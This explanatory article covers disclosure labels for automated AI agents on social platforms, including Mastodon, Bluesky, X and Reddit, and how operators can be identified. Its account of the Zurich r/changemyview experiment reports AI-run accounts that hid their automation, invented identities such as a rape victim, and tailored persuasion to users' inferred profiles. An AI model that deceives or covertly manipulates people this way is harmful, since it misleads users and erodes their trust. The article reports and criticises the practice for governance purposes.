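# Labelling automated AI agents on social platforms: disclosure of operator and purpose, and its use in moderation

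## Automated accounts, their operators and those who moderate them

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account on which software posts or takes other actions without a person performing each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts the software and is responsible for what it does. Bots have been on social platforms almost from the start, and many are useful, such as those that post storm warnings or train delays. Now that language models are good at conversation, bots can also argue and express sympathy, and readers often cannot tell from the text that no person wrote it. Platforms have begun to ask operators to state on the account that it is automated, who runs it and sometimes what it is for. People disagree about how much operators should have to disclose and what anyone gains from the disclosure.

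Software can operate an account in two ways. The standard way is through the platform's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programs send directly to the platform's servers. The operator obtains a key, which the program attaches to each request, such as publishing a post or fetching replies. The platform can see which requests used each key, and can limit the key's request rate or revoke it. API use therefore gives the platform some evidence of automation even when the operator declares nothing, though the evidence is not conclusive because people also post through third-party apps that use the API. The other way is to control a browser. The program opens the site, types into the text box and clicks the button, which looks to the platform much like a person doing the same, so this method suits operators who want to avoid detection.

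A scheduled bot follows fixed instructions. For example, the operator of an account that posts a harbour's tide table at six every morning could write next week's posts today. An AI agent is an automated account in which an AI model decides what to post or do, within limits that the operator sets. SU Sleuth, a YouTube account that researchers ran and described in *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), was one. The software checked the claims in a video and then wrote comments meant to challenge the prevailing view and start a debate. The researchers set this goal but could not have listed the comments in advance, because the model chose the wording.

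### What an account can disclose, and who attaches the label

SU Sleuth's profile identified the account as an AI agent meant to check facts and spark discussion. The profile did not disclose who ran the account or whether a person approved its comments before they appeared. The researchers also did not reveal that "SU" stood for Stanford University.

"Disclosure" covers four separate facts, and an operator can give any of them without the others. The first and most basic is that software runs the account. The second is the operator's identity, which gives readers and moderators somebody to hold responsible. The third is the agent's purpose. The fourth is its autonomy level, a declared grade of how far the agent acts without a person approving each action. Autonomy can vary a great deal behind the same profile. A model may draft posts for a person to publish, or it may run unattended for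 weeks.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an "automated" label would give visitors almost no information. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the platform's total, to four accounts and concluded that a single person controlled them all. The accounts went through posts in sequence and commented in rapid succession. Each account's comments were more varied than the norm on the site, which is evidence against this conclusion, but independent agents would be unlikely to keep such timing by chance. A visitor who took the site for a society of independent machines lacked information about who operated the accounts and how autonomous they were.

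A label's usefulness also depends on who attaches it. An account can label itself, as with Bluesky's bot label; the platform can label it, as with Reddit's App label; or a third party that controls neither can publish its own judgement. A self-label is reliable only if the operator is honest. A platform's label depends on what the platform knows from registration or detection, and a third party's label has an effect only if somebody chooses to read it.

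The AT Protocol, the open system on which Bluesky runs, records the source of each label. Each account keeps its posts, profile and other records in a repository, a cryptographically signed public store, so anyone can check that a record came from that account. Each account also has a DID (decentralised identifier), a permanent string that stays the same when the account changes its name. According to the protocol's *Labels* specification, a label consists mainly of the issuer's DID, the account or single post it applies to, and a short value such as "spam". An account stores a self-label inside a record in its own repository, while an outside service signs its labels with its own key.

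A valid signature proves who issued a label, but not that the label is true. Similarly, a DID identifies an account, but not the person behind it. A label's value is meant to be a plain token of at most 128 bytes, and the specification strongly recommends against putting lists, scores or web addresses in it. A label can therefore carry the word "bot", but an operator's name or a description of purpose has to go in a profile or a separate record.

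### Labels on accounts and labels on content

An account label describes who or what is posting, while a content label describes a single item, such as an image, video or article. Either can apply without the other. A painter who posts one AI-generated picture among her own has posted AI content from an ordinary human account, whereas the tide-table bot is automated but posts nothing that an AI model wrote.

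Most platforms' AI disclosure rules concern individual pieces of content. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public policy pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Twenty-five platforms applied their existing rules, such as those against impersonation or abuse, to AI material. Eighteen had provisions for disclosing or labelling AI material. Of those 18, 14 had rules on disclosure by users, and the other four only described how the platform itself detects and labels such material.

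Platforms differ in what triggers the duty to disclose. YouTube, TikTok and four others require disclosure when the material looks realistic enough to mislead. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv base the duty on authorship, judged by how much of the work AI did. OnlyFans and Pixabay are the only platforms that require disclosure of all AI-generated content, while Behance and Flickr encourage it but don't require it. The rules on realistic media are mostly aimed at images, audio and video, so an agent that posted political arguments only in plain text could comply with many of them without disclosing anything. Enforcement also focuses on individual items. Nine platforms check files for watermarks or provenance data left by the generating tool, but an account has no such file to check.

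Gao and colleagues show that platforms' AI-specific rules mostly covered what people post. A rule requiring a caption on a synthetic video, for example, gives a moderator little help in working out who is behind an account. The study does not show that platforms lacked rules on bots, because it searched for terms such as "AI", "deepfake" and "synthetic" and would have missed a policy on automated accounts that used none of those words. Its figures also date from mid-2025.

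### Who moderates

A moderator here is anyone who enforces rules on accounts and posts. Platform staff have the most power. They can see login records and API keys that outsiders can't, suspend an account across the whole site, and use automated filters that act before any person looks. YouTube's filter removed many of SU Sleuth's first comments, and the researchers suspected either the links in them or the open disclosure that the account was a bot. Comments got through more often once the researchers dropped the links and posted less frequently. Users could still see that the account was an AI, so the links and the pace seem likelier causes than the disclosure.

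Community volunteers moderate only part of a platform. On Reddit, they write the rules of their own forum (a "subreddit"), remove or lock comments there and ban accounts from taking part, but only the company can remove an account from Reddit altogether. Volunteers mostly rely on what an account shows publicly, so a declaration could give them information that staff might find in the logs.

The AT Protocol allows independent labelling services, but they can only attach labels. A user's app sends the server a list of the services whose labels it wants, and the app and server then determine whether a label produces a warning, hides a post or does nothing. Even the protocol's special "takedown" label removes material from view only if the request specifies that the server should honour takedown labels from that service. A service could therefore label thousands of undeclared bots accurately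 without affecting people whose apps do not use it.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to join debates on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling anyone. The case made undeclared agents a public issue. The forum has nearly four million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta".

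*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own write-up, describes how software picked new posts and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. In the first, language models were given only the post. In the second, they were also given the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained further on comments that had won deltas. For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, ran them through a knock-out tournament with a language model as judge, and published the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours. The write-up calls the accounts "semi-automated" because a researcher checked each comment for harm before it was published. A label saying only that the accounts were automated would not have disclosed this human review.

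Many of the comments relied on invented identities and experiences. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement by the forum's volunteer moderators, listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later examined the released archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. It found that 42.9% of the comments claimed an identity and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. A language model coded the comments and people checked samples, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their general size. One account argued against a user who thought AI should never interact with people on social media, according to NBC 6's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*.

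The operators also falsely claimed, in the prompt for their profiling model, that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the prompt.

The replies won deltas at rates of 17% in the first treatment, 18% with personal profiles and 9% with the specially trained model, against a baseline of about 3% for human commenters. These figures come from an unpublished draft and cover only 478 of 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8% per comment, which is still well above the human baseline. The accounts did not disclose that they were automated in any treatment, so the experiment shows that hidden agents could persuade people, but not how much this depended on their being hidden. Jaidka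 and Ahmed conclude that disclosure mandates alone would not be enough. They may be right, but the same gap weakens their conclusion, because it cannot be tested on comments from undeclared accounts.

According to the write-up, no user of the forum voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 accounts in the operation, and the moderators list 13 as still active, which is consistent with the spokesperson's claim. Reddit's systems could recognise inauthentic accounts but not who operated them or for what purpose, so the company did not know that an experiment was under way.

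The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the study, and said that disclosure would have made it unfeasible. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and told the community on 26 April. They locked the comments but left them up so that members could read what the software had told them. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the forum's rules required disclosure of AI in comments and prohibited bots. Labelling the accounts would therefore have let the volunteer moderators remove them in November 2024.

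Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice beforehand to follow the platform's rules. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The moderators and Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the damage went beyond the people the accounts had addressed. Gilbert asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Reddit's other measures did not rely on operators to declare anything. It said that it had improved its detection tools and, as Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) noted, that it would do more to verify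 that its users are human.

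## The case for a simple automation label

On the least demanding view of disclosure, an operator only has to state that software runs the account. Mastodon and Bluesky both have labels of this kind. A yes-or-no label is easy to set, readers can understand it at a glance, and an app can sort accounts by it. The operator doesn't have to give a name, which matters to hobbyists who run bots under a pseudonym. X's label requires more. According to X's *About automated account labels*, an operator who turns it on also connects a human-run account, so that everyone can see who manages the bot. More operators should also be willing to follow a rule that requires less.

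### Mastodon's tick-box

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers that exchange posts through the ActivityPub protocol. To label a bot, its operator ticks "This is an automated account" in the profile editor on the server's website. *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, from the user guide Fedi.Tips, presents this as good manners for anyone whose account is not monitored by a person. Individual servers can make the label compulsory.

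The tick also changes the `type` field in the account's public description, which servers fetch from one another. According to its ActivityPub documentation, Mastodon treats an account as a `Person` by default and reads `Application` or `Service` as a bot flag. It gives its own bot accounts the type `Service`, as a developer pointed out in the discussion of *FEP-2677*, a proposal about how servers identify themselves to each other. GoToSocial's *Actors and Actor Properties* describes the same choice for a different server program, so a Mastodon server can recognise a bot that runs on GoToSocial even though no company controls both.

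When an app requests an account's details from a Mastodon server, the response includes a field named `bot`, which is either true or false. Mastodon added this field in version 2.4.0 and keeps it separate from `note`, which holds the free text of the biography.

Even a yes-or-no bot label can be vague. Mastodon's definition of `bot` covers accounts that might act automatically, may not be monitored, or identify themselves as robots. Someone who automates a news feed but reads every reply fits the first description but not the second. According to Fedi.Tips, a bot's maintainer will also occasionally post by hand from the bot's account. Mastodon's test also counts accounts that people wouldn't normally think of as bots, such as the `Application` accounts that many servers use to fetch cryptographic keys from other servers.

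The default matters more than these odd cases. If an operator never opens the profile editor, the account keeps the default type `Person`, so the absence of a tick isn't evidence that a human runs the account, though a tick is fairly good evidence of automation.

### Bluesky's "bot" value

Version 1.119 of the Bluesky app, released in March 2026, gave operators a setting for labelling their own accounts. The label appears on the profile and on posts, according to Bluesky Directory's *Issue 70* (2026), a newsletter about the network. What the app reads is a short entry in the account's profile record, which also holds the display name and the biography. For the tide-table bot described earlier, the record could look like this:

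```json
{
  "$type": "app.bsky.actor.profile",
  "displayName": "Harbour Tides",
  "description": "Tide times, every morning at six.",
  "labels": {
    "$type": "com.atproto.label.defs#selfLabels",
    "values": [{ "val": "bot" }]
  }
}
```

The first `$type` identifies this as a Bluesky profile, which determines the fields software should expect. `displayName` is the name readers see, and `description` is the biography. The `labels` field holds the declaration, and its own `$type` marks the contents as self-labels. `values` is a list because an account can carry several self-labels. Each entry has a `val`, which is the label's text, in this case `bot`.

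The label needs no field for its issuer because it sits in the account's own signed repository. It needs no expiry date because the operator can delete the label at any time. This makes the label easy to correct, but it also means that an account labelled today may not be labelled next week.

Operators who prefer to set the label from their program can copy a short function from *Build an Agent*, atproto's official tutorial, which recommends the label as best practice. The function fetches the current profile, replaces the whole `labels` entry, keeps the other fields and writes the record back. An operator needs to run it only once, but it removes any other self-label the account already had.

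A simple automation label takes about as little effort as a declaration can. The AI agent astral100, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model and publishes essays about bots on Bluesky, reports that roughly 59% of the agents it has tracked use the label, though these are not a random sample.

### Seeing the label and filtering by it

Readers on both networks can see the label. Filtering is harder than the argument for simple labels tends to assume.

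Fedi.Tips explains in its guide to filters that Mastodon users can hide posts containing chosen words, phrases, hashtags or emoji, but the guide doesn't list account type. *Bot and Post Automation*, from the Mastodon server Hachyderm, requires every bot to tick the automation box and almost all bots to also put the hashtag #hachybots in every post, so that people can opt out by filtering the hashtag. The server would have little reason to ask for the hashtag if the tick-box alone gave users an easy way to hide bots' posts. An app developer could still build a filter on the `bot` field, which apps can read.

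Bluesky has a more elaborate system for acting on labels. For many kinds of label, users can choose to ignore it, see a warning first or hide the post, according to a guide to the app's settings by the digital rights group EFF. The effect also depends on what the label is attached to. A label on an account affects everything the account does. According to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, a profile label affects only the profile itself, such as the avatar, and never hides posts or removes the account from lists. Operators write the bot label into the profile record, so it is a profile label.

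In an April 2026 essay, astral100 nevertheless states that users can filter labelled agents, but doesn't explain how. Under the documented rules, the ordinary hide setting wouldn't filter them. Other software could, because profile records are public. For example, someone who builds a custom feed can check each author's profile and leave out those with the `bot` value. For now it seems safest to treat the label as something readers can see and developers can use for filtering.

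Later in 2026, Bluesky introduced another one-value declaration, which lets people ask apps to keep their posts out of algorithmic recommendations. *Using the Content Visibility Declaration* (Ray, 2026) explains that the app writes a record with a single true-or-false field, and that other apps should limit the account's posts in feeds such as Discover when the value is true. Both people and bots can use the setting. An operator could use it to keep a bot out of strangers' feeds, but it doesn't let readers filter out accounts that carry the bot label.

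The `bot` label lacks an instruction like the one in the September declaration, which specifies what the account's owner wants. An app that finds `bot` still needs a rule for how to treat the account. Supporters of simple labels can fairly count this as an advantage, since one reader may want to hide every bot and another may want only a badge.

### Labels from independent services

Self-labels leave out every operator who would rather not use one. On Bluesky, an independent labelling service can fill some of this gap by labelling accounts without their consent. With invented identifiers, such a label could look like this:

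```json
{
  "ver": 1,
  "src": "did:plc:labelling-service",
  "uri": "did:plc:suspected-bot",
  "val": "likely-bot",
  "cts": "2026-05-04T09:00:00Z",
  "sig": { "$bytes": "..." }
}
```

`ver` is the version of the label format. `src` is the DID of the service, and `uri` identifies what the label applies to, here a whole account. `val` works as it does in a self-label. `cts` is the creation time, which the protocol doesn't verify, and `sig` is the service's signature. The object needs all these fields because it is distributed outside the repository of the account it describes.

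Anyone can start a labelling service. According to atproto's *Creating a Labeler*, the operator publishes a record that lists the service's label values and gives each one a definition, a readable name, a severity and a default setting, which applies until the subscriber changes it. Turner explains in *How to use Bluesky Labellers* that a subscriber can hide all posts from users who carry a given label. Subscriptions aren't public, although Bluesky notes that the servers handling the requests can infer who subscribes to which service.

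So an outside service's label can let users hide a bot's posts through the ordinary settings, which the operator's own label apparently can't. A service could combine the two by reading the public profiles, finding every account with the `bot` value and issuing its own account-wide label to each. Its subscribers would then have a working bot filter based entirely on operators' own declarations.

Labelling accounts that have declared nothing is much less certain, because the service has to judge. One approach is to let other users vote. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms lists the code for a labeller that does this. Users vote on an account by replying "bad bot", which counts as a vote that it is a bot, or "good bot". Those who identify bots accurately over time earn the title of "blade runner". Voting could spot bots that their operators hide, but it could also mark a person who writes stiffly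 or has annoyed a lot of people.

Someone wrongly labelled a bot can't delete the label, because it isn't in their repository. The service that issued it has to retract it by publishing a second label with the same source, subject and value, and with the `neg` field set to true. Under atproto's specification, this withdraws the earlier claim but doesn't certify the opposite, so the person gets no statement that they are human. A self-label avoids this problem because the operator knows whether software runs the account, and few people have a reason to falsely label themselves as bots.

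### ComradeClaw's biography

Many operators disclose automation in a third way, by writing it in the account's biography. The biography of the Bluesky account ComradeClaw reads "Autonomous bot documenting worker cooperatives, mutual aid networks", but the account had no bot label when astral100 described it in 2026. It had 673 posts and 17 followers at the time, and one user had remarked that it was hard to tell that the posts came from an AI.

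ComradeClaw's operator used the account's biography to disclose that it was automated and what it posted about, and the label can't hold the second of these. A reader who opened the profile would have learned both, but someone who saw a post in a feed would have seen no badge. An app that checked the `labels` field would have found nothing.

Searching biographies for the word "bot" would be a poor way to identify automated accounts. The sample account in Mastodon's API documentation belongs to a computer science student whose profile has a field called "Bots" with links to several bot accounts, but whose own `bot` value is false. A word search would wrongly flag this account. It would miss SU Sleuth if that account's profile used only the words "AI agent", and it would miss most automated accounts with biographies in other languages. A language model would make fewer of these mistakes, but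 it would still have to infer what the operator could have disclosed by ticking a box.

The biography is still useful. A careful operator can set the label for software to read and also include a sentence in the biography for people. ComradeClaw's operator may not have known that the label existed, in which case a prompt from the app would probably fix the problem.

### What one bit leaves out

The main objection to the simple label is that it puts very different accounts in one category. An account that posts storm warnings gets the same label as an agent that argues about elections. In the official Bluesky tutorial, for example, the reader builds a bot that posts a smiling emoji every three hours and labels it. The reader then turns the same account into "The Oracle", a fortune-telling AI agent that uses a Claude model to answer anyone who mentions it, and the label does not change.

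The word "bot" also has associations that the operator may not want. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021) acknowledged that it makes many people think of spam or Russian troll farms. An accurately labelled bot can still be a nuisance, so Fedi.Tips is too generous when it calls Mastodon's label the sign of a good bot on the grounds that the owner chose to apply it. Curation Lab, another account that astral100 documented, carried Bluesky's label while it searched art hashtags and posted formulaic criticism every two minutes. It told the poster of a Gisèle Freund portrait of Frida Kahlo that the lighting could be more dramatic. The account's website sold passes for digital collectibles.

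Supporters of a simple label reply that moderators should decide how to treat an account by what it does. More disclosure might not have helped with Curation Lab, since its operator could have entered "art criticism" as the purpose and left out the sales. Its posts, however, were public and easy to judge. Hachyderm, for example, limits bots to five automated posts a day unless the server grants an exception. Bots there may reply only to posts that tag them, may not respond to keywords or hashtags, and may not keep answering every message in a thread because of one early mention. Curation Lab posted every two minutes, so it would have reached the daily limit in about ten minutes.

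Rundle (2023), in *So you want to make a fediverse bot?*, gives similar advice to operators on Mastodon and related networks. Rundle's first recommendation is to label the bot. The bot should also normally post no more than three times a day, and should not follow, mention or even like posts by anyone who hasn't agreed to contact. Moderators can enforce rules like these without knowing what an operator intended. A weather bot that replied to everyone who mentioned rain would break them, while a political agent that posted only when summoned would not.

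A label and rules on conduct deal well with most spam, but Hachyderm and Rundle both ask for more. Hachyderm requires every bot to verify itself with the server. Rundle asks operators to explain in the profile how the bot works and how to reach its owner, and to plan for shutting it down. If a bot that posts extreme weather warnings stopped without notice, it could harm people who depend on it without breaking any rule about posting too much.

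Rules on conduct also work best when the harm is visible in a single account's posts. The Zurich accounts delayed their replies and wrote to people who had invited argument, so rules on posting frequency and consent might well have let them through. A bot label would have been enough on r/changemyview, which banned bots, but on a forum that allowed labelled bots it would not have shown moderators that one team ran all the accounts.

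## The case for naming an accountable operator

If every Zurich account had named the same operator, a moderator who found one of them could have looked for the rest. Some platforms and researchers therefore want automated accounts to name a responsible party as well as carry a label. They want that party to be reachable when the account misbehaves, able to stop it, and to face a penalty if they don't.

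Suppose a storm-warning bot malfunctions overnight and keeps reposting an old hurricane alert. If its label identifies it as automated but doesn't name an operator, readers can't alert anyone who could fix it. The platform can suspend the account, but that would also stop any genuine warnings, whereas an operator could correct the fault and leave the bot running.

Even people who depend on a bot may not know who runs it. In October 2026, when Reddit told developers to move their bots to its own platform, it also asked moderators to contact the company if they didn't know who maintained a bot their community relied on. The request appears in *Reddit Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of Reddit's announcements.

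Penalties also work better when they apply to the person running the bot. An operator who loses one bot account can open another within minutes. Losing a personal account, several other bots and API access would be a much harsher penalty, but to impose it the platform has to know that they all belong to the same operator.

### X's rules

X's developer guidelines set three disclosure conditions for every automated account that uses its API. The operator must turn on the "Automated" profile label, state in the biography that the account is a bot and who operates it (for example, "Bot by @yourcompany"), and link the bot to a human-managed account "for accountability and contact purposes". X may audit a developer's compliance up to once a year.

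Under X's *Automation rules*, which the company updated in April 2026, anyone who deploys or operates an AI reply bot also needs "prior written and explicit approval from X". An approved bot may reply only to people who have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and only once per interaction. Because the operator has to apply before the bot's first reply, X should know whom to contact about any approved agent, but the process doesn't identify operators who don't apply.

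X describes these duties differently on different pages, so it is hard to tell how much is compulsory. X's *Developer Policy*, part of the contract for API access, requires bot operators to indicate clearly what the account is and who is responsible for it. However, the policy describes a statement in the biography only as "a good way" to do this, and its passage on bots requires neither the label nor a linked account. X's help page on the label attributes both the label and linked-account requirements to the Automation rules, but the April 2026 text of the rules contains neither. The rules do bind API developers to the Developer Policy, so these developers must still identify a responsible party.

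Some of the confusion probably comes from the label's history. In 2020, Twitter (now X) told developers to indicate which accounts were bots and who ran them. It made an optional label available to all bots in 2022. The help page still describes accounts receiving the label after they accept an invitation to a "test group", a few lines below the statement that labels are required.

The pages also differ on AI approval and browser automation. The developer guidelines require approval under the heading "AI-Generated Content & Replies", while the Automation rules mention only reply bots, so it is unclear whether an agent that posts but never replies needs approval. Automating the site through a browser results in permanent suspension under the guidelines, but only "may" do so under the rules. A cautious operator would follow the stricter wording in each case.

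X handles operator disclosure more neatly for bots that developers create through its chat interface. These accounts have no password or login, and software can act as the bot only by presenting a token, a secret string that X shows the developer once. The token lets software read posts and exchange direct messages, but not publish posts. Every such bot carries the label "Automated by @owner", which points to the X account that owns the app, so the owner doesn't have to write a biography or remember to set a label. The owner can also revoke the token with one command, which stops the software from acting through the account without deleting the account.

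This comes close to what supporters of operator disclosure want, since readers can see whom to contact and the owner can shut the app off. But the owner of an app may not be the person who decides what it does. If a political campaign hired an agency to build a chat bot, the label could name the agency but not the campaign.

### Reddit's App label

Reddit began labelling the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes a "Developer Platform App" label for apps built on Reddit's own Developer Platform and an "App" label for other permitted automated accounts, which Reddit has identified itself or learned about through registration. Reddit notified the accounts it had identified and asked developers to register their existing apps, partly so that its staff would have "the best way to contact you".

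The label applies to the whole account, so Reddit encourages developers to use separate accounts for automation and personal activity. PPC Land (2026) points out that a moderator who automates repetitive work with a script could receive the App label even if they write all their comments by hand. The label would correctly indicate that software sometimes uses the account, but it would be misleading about the comments.

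Neither kind of label names the operator. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person", according to Social Media Today. The marketing agency Foundation shows the profile of u/TextDetectorBot, where a pop-up by the App badge contains the words "This account is automated" and the date the account joined. A pinned post names an account to contact, but the label does not. Registration gives Reddit a way to reach the developer, but readers and volunteer moderators depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

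Reddit has since begun to restrict accounts and apps that do not register. In September 2026, according to Releasebot, it began to exclude posts and comments from recommendations if the account had been asked to register its automation or verify that it was human, and had done neither. Rijo (2026) describes the consequences for developers in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Reddit stopped taking new requests for public API access on 31 October. On 12 January 2027 it will begin to cut off apps and users that have not registered or responded to its outreach, and in March it will end the remaining public access. Developers will then need to run their bots on Reddit's platform or hold a commercial agreement. Rijo's headline gives the number of registered apps as 14,000.

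Rijo notes that TechCrunch reported the January deadline as a plain requirement to register, but that Reddit's wording suggests answering its messages may be enough for now. Even that looser test would show whether anybody still maintains a bot, since an abandoned one will fail it. Supporters of accountable operators should welcome that result in principle, although a community that has used the bot for years may not.

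Reddit designed the API changes to limit scraping, the bulk copying of posts by software, more than to make bots accountable. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) attributes the wider clampdown to the company's commercial interests. A company that wants to control access to its data needs to know who its developers are, but it has much less reason to tell the people who read the bots' comments.

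### Checking a claim about the operator

Naming an operator is of little use if an account can name anyone. The following table ranks five ways to support an account's claim about who operates it, roughly by how hard each would make it to name a person or organisation without their consent.

| How the account identifies its operator | What a false claim would take | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Typing another name | "Bot by @yourcompany" in a biography |
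| One-way reference | Copying another account's public handle or DID | A field in the bot's record that contains the operator's DID |
| Link confirmed from both accounts | Control of the other account, or its owner's consent | Matching records in two AT Protocol repositories |
| Registration with the platform | Getting false details past the platform's checks | Reddit's app registration |
| Cryptographic signature | The private key of the supposed operator | A credential that the operator signs for the agent |

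A one-way reference is only slightly better than free text. Software can follow it, which makes it easier to find all the bots that name the same operator. But a clickable link can look verified, so it may mislead readers more than a line in a biography would.

The order of the last two, signatures and registration, is debatable. Anyone can check a signature without trusting the platform, but it proves only that the key holder agreed, and the key may belong to a brand-new account. Registration depends on the platform's checks, and a platform that asks only for an email address may end up with a list of disposable addresses. Still, registration is more useful for penalties, because it lets the platform cut off all of an operator's API keys at once, which a signature alone can't do. On the AT Protocol, a link confirmed from both accounts is also a signed link, because each account signs its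 own repository.

An example shows why the second account matters. Suppose that an agent called Ferry Facts posts false claims that a city's ferries are unsafe. To look respectable, its operator publishes a record naming the city library as the operator. Some record formats on the AT Protocol have a field for this. With invented identifiers, the important part could look like this:

```json
{
  "account": "did:plc:ferry-facts",
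  "operator": "did:plc:city-library"
}
```

An app that checks only this record will find nothing wrong. The signature is valid because Ferry Facts did publish the record, and the operator's DID is valid and leads to the library's real account. If the app stopped there, it might display "Operated by City Library" on the agent's profile, and the library would start receiving complaints about ferries.

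The app also needs to look in the library's repository for a record that points back to the agent:

```json
{
  "account": "did:plc:city-library",
  "operates": "did:plc:ferry-facts"
}
```

The library never published such a record, and the operator of Ferry Facts can't add one without access to the library's account. The app should show the claim as unconfirmed or leave it out. It shouldn't call the claim false on this evidence alone, because an honest operator might have forgotten to publish the second record.

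The operator of Ferry Facts could respond by opening another account, copying the library's name and logo, and using that account to confirm the link. A confirmed link proves only that whoever controls each account agreed to it, and one person may control both. Readers would need other evidence that the second account belongs to the library, such as a link from the library's website. The check would still make the deception harder, because the operator would have to maintain a fake library account that the real library could report for impersonation.

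### Identifiers for agents

An account is an imperfect way to identify an agent, because one agent may post through accounts on several platforms, and an operator may replace the agent behind an account without changing the account's name. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. They compare this to an identifier for a particular Boeing 747, which can also lead to information about other 747s. They think IDs are most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, such as those that contact real people, as many agents on social platforms do.

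*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains how agent IDs could help after something has gone wrong. An agent may create sub-agents to do parts of its work. If one of them posted abuse, an ID could link it to the agent that created it, and the platform could restrict that agent specifically. Ordinary access tokens can't do this. Tokens issued under OAuth, the common standard for letting an app use an account without its password, can't link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to their creator.

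An agent's ID must also lead to a person if anyone is to be held responsible. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permission to act. The human uses their DID to issue a signed credential to the agent's DID. It specifies what the agent may do and until when, and the owner can revoke it early if the agent behaves maliciously. In the ferry example, the agent's operator could write the library's DID into a record but couldn't produce a credential signed by the library.

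*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends something similar under the heading "traceable identity". It calls for credentials limited in scope and time that the agent can't transfer. Under its proposal, agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials and show who authorised an agent. The organisations that deploy agents would renew the credentials when an agent or its underlying model changes. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to the environment where the agent should run, so that a thief couldn't use it elsewhere.

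Revoking a credential stops an agent only where somebody checks the credential. If a social platform accepted posts without one, an agent whose owner had withdrawn permission could keep posting. X's chat bots don't have this problem because they can't act without the token.

Longer chains of responsibility are harder to verify. The campaign in the earlier example might authorise the agency, which would authorise an agent, which might create sub-agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, says that each step should narrow the permitted actions, so that no sub-agent can do anything the original person or organisation didn't authorise. The review found no deployed standard for verifying a chain with several steps and describes this as the central gap in accountability. A moderator could therefore trace a post to the agency and still not learn that the campaign had ordered it.

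The operator is easier to identify when an agent acts through a person's own account. X tells users that they are "ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account", including actions by connected apps. Under X's Automation rules, connecting an app through OAuth isn't sufficient consent to automated posting, so the developer must also describe the automated actions, obtain the user's express consent and stop when the user asks. If the app's purpose changes substantially, the developer must obtain consent again.

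*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also starts from the user's authority, but argues that a platform therefore shouldn't stop people from using an AI agent to reach content they could reach themselves, just as it shouldn't dictate their choice of browser. This conflicts with X's ban on browser automation. The argument is strongest for an agent that reads on its user's behalf, because an agent that posts affects other people, who have their own interest in knowing who authorised it. The paper also includes transparency among its three principles.

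The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in November 2025 that it was too early to judge whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. It listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as open problems. Social platforms needn't wait for solutions, because a moderator could learn most of what they need to know about an ordinary bot from a confirmed link between two accounts. More elaborate schemes would mainly help with agents that work across several services or create sub-agents.

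### Operators who have reasons to stay unnamed

The main objection to naming operators is that it would endanger some of them. A hobbyist may only want to keep an employer from finding their joke bot, but an activist who runs a bot that reposts deleted government statements could face arrest. Requiring names could remove useful bots and leave many of the harmful ones, because the activist might shut the bot down while a spammer would enter a false name and continue.

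Publishing an agent's identity also creates security risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. They might manipulate an agent into revealing private information or making a payment. They could also steal an ID, and the record would then point to the wrong person.

X's rules are less intrusive than they may sound, because they don't necessarily require the operator to publish a legal name. One of the sample biographies uses a handle and the other a company name, and a handle can be a pseudonym. An operator who uses a pseudonym can still answer complaints and switch off a bot, and X can still suspend their accounts, but a person who wants to sue the operator would need more identifying information.

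A link to a pseudonymous account can still reveal who owns it, because years of posts may show where the person lives, what they do for a living and who their friends are. The operator could open a new account just to manage the bot, but losing it would hardly matter to them. An old, well-connected account is a better guarantee of good behaviour, partly because the owner would hate to lose it, but it is also the account most likely to identify them, and no technical format removes this trade-off.

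Supporters of operator disclosure can reply that a platform can know who the operator is without publishing the name. With Reddit's App label, readers already see that an account is automated, while the company holds the developer's contact details. A platform could go further by forwarding complaints to the operator and telling moderators when several bots have the same operator, without revealing who the operator is.

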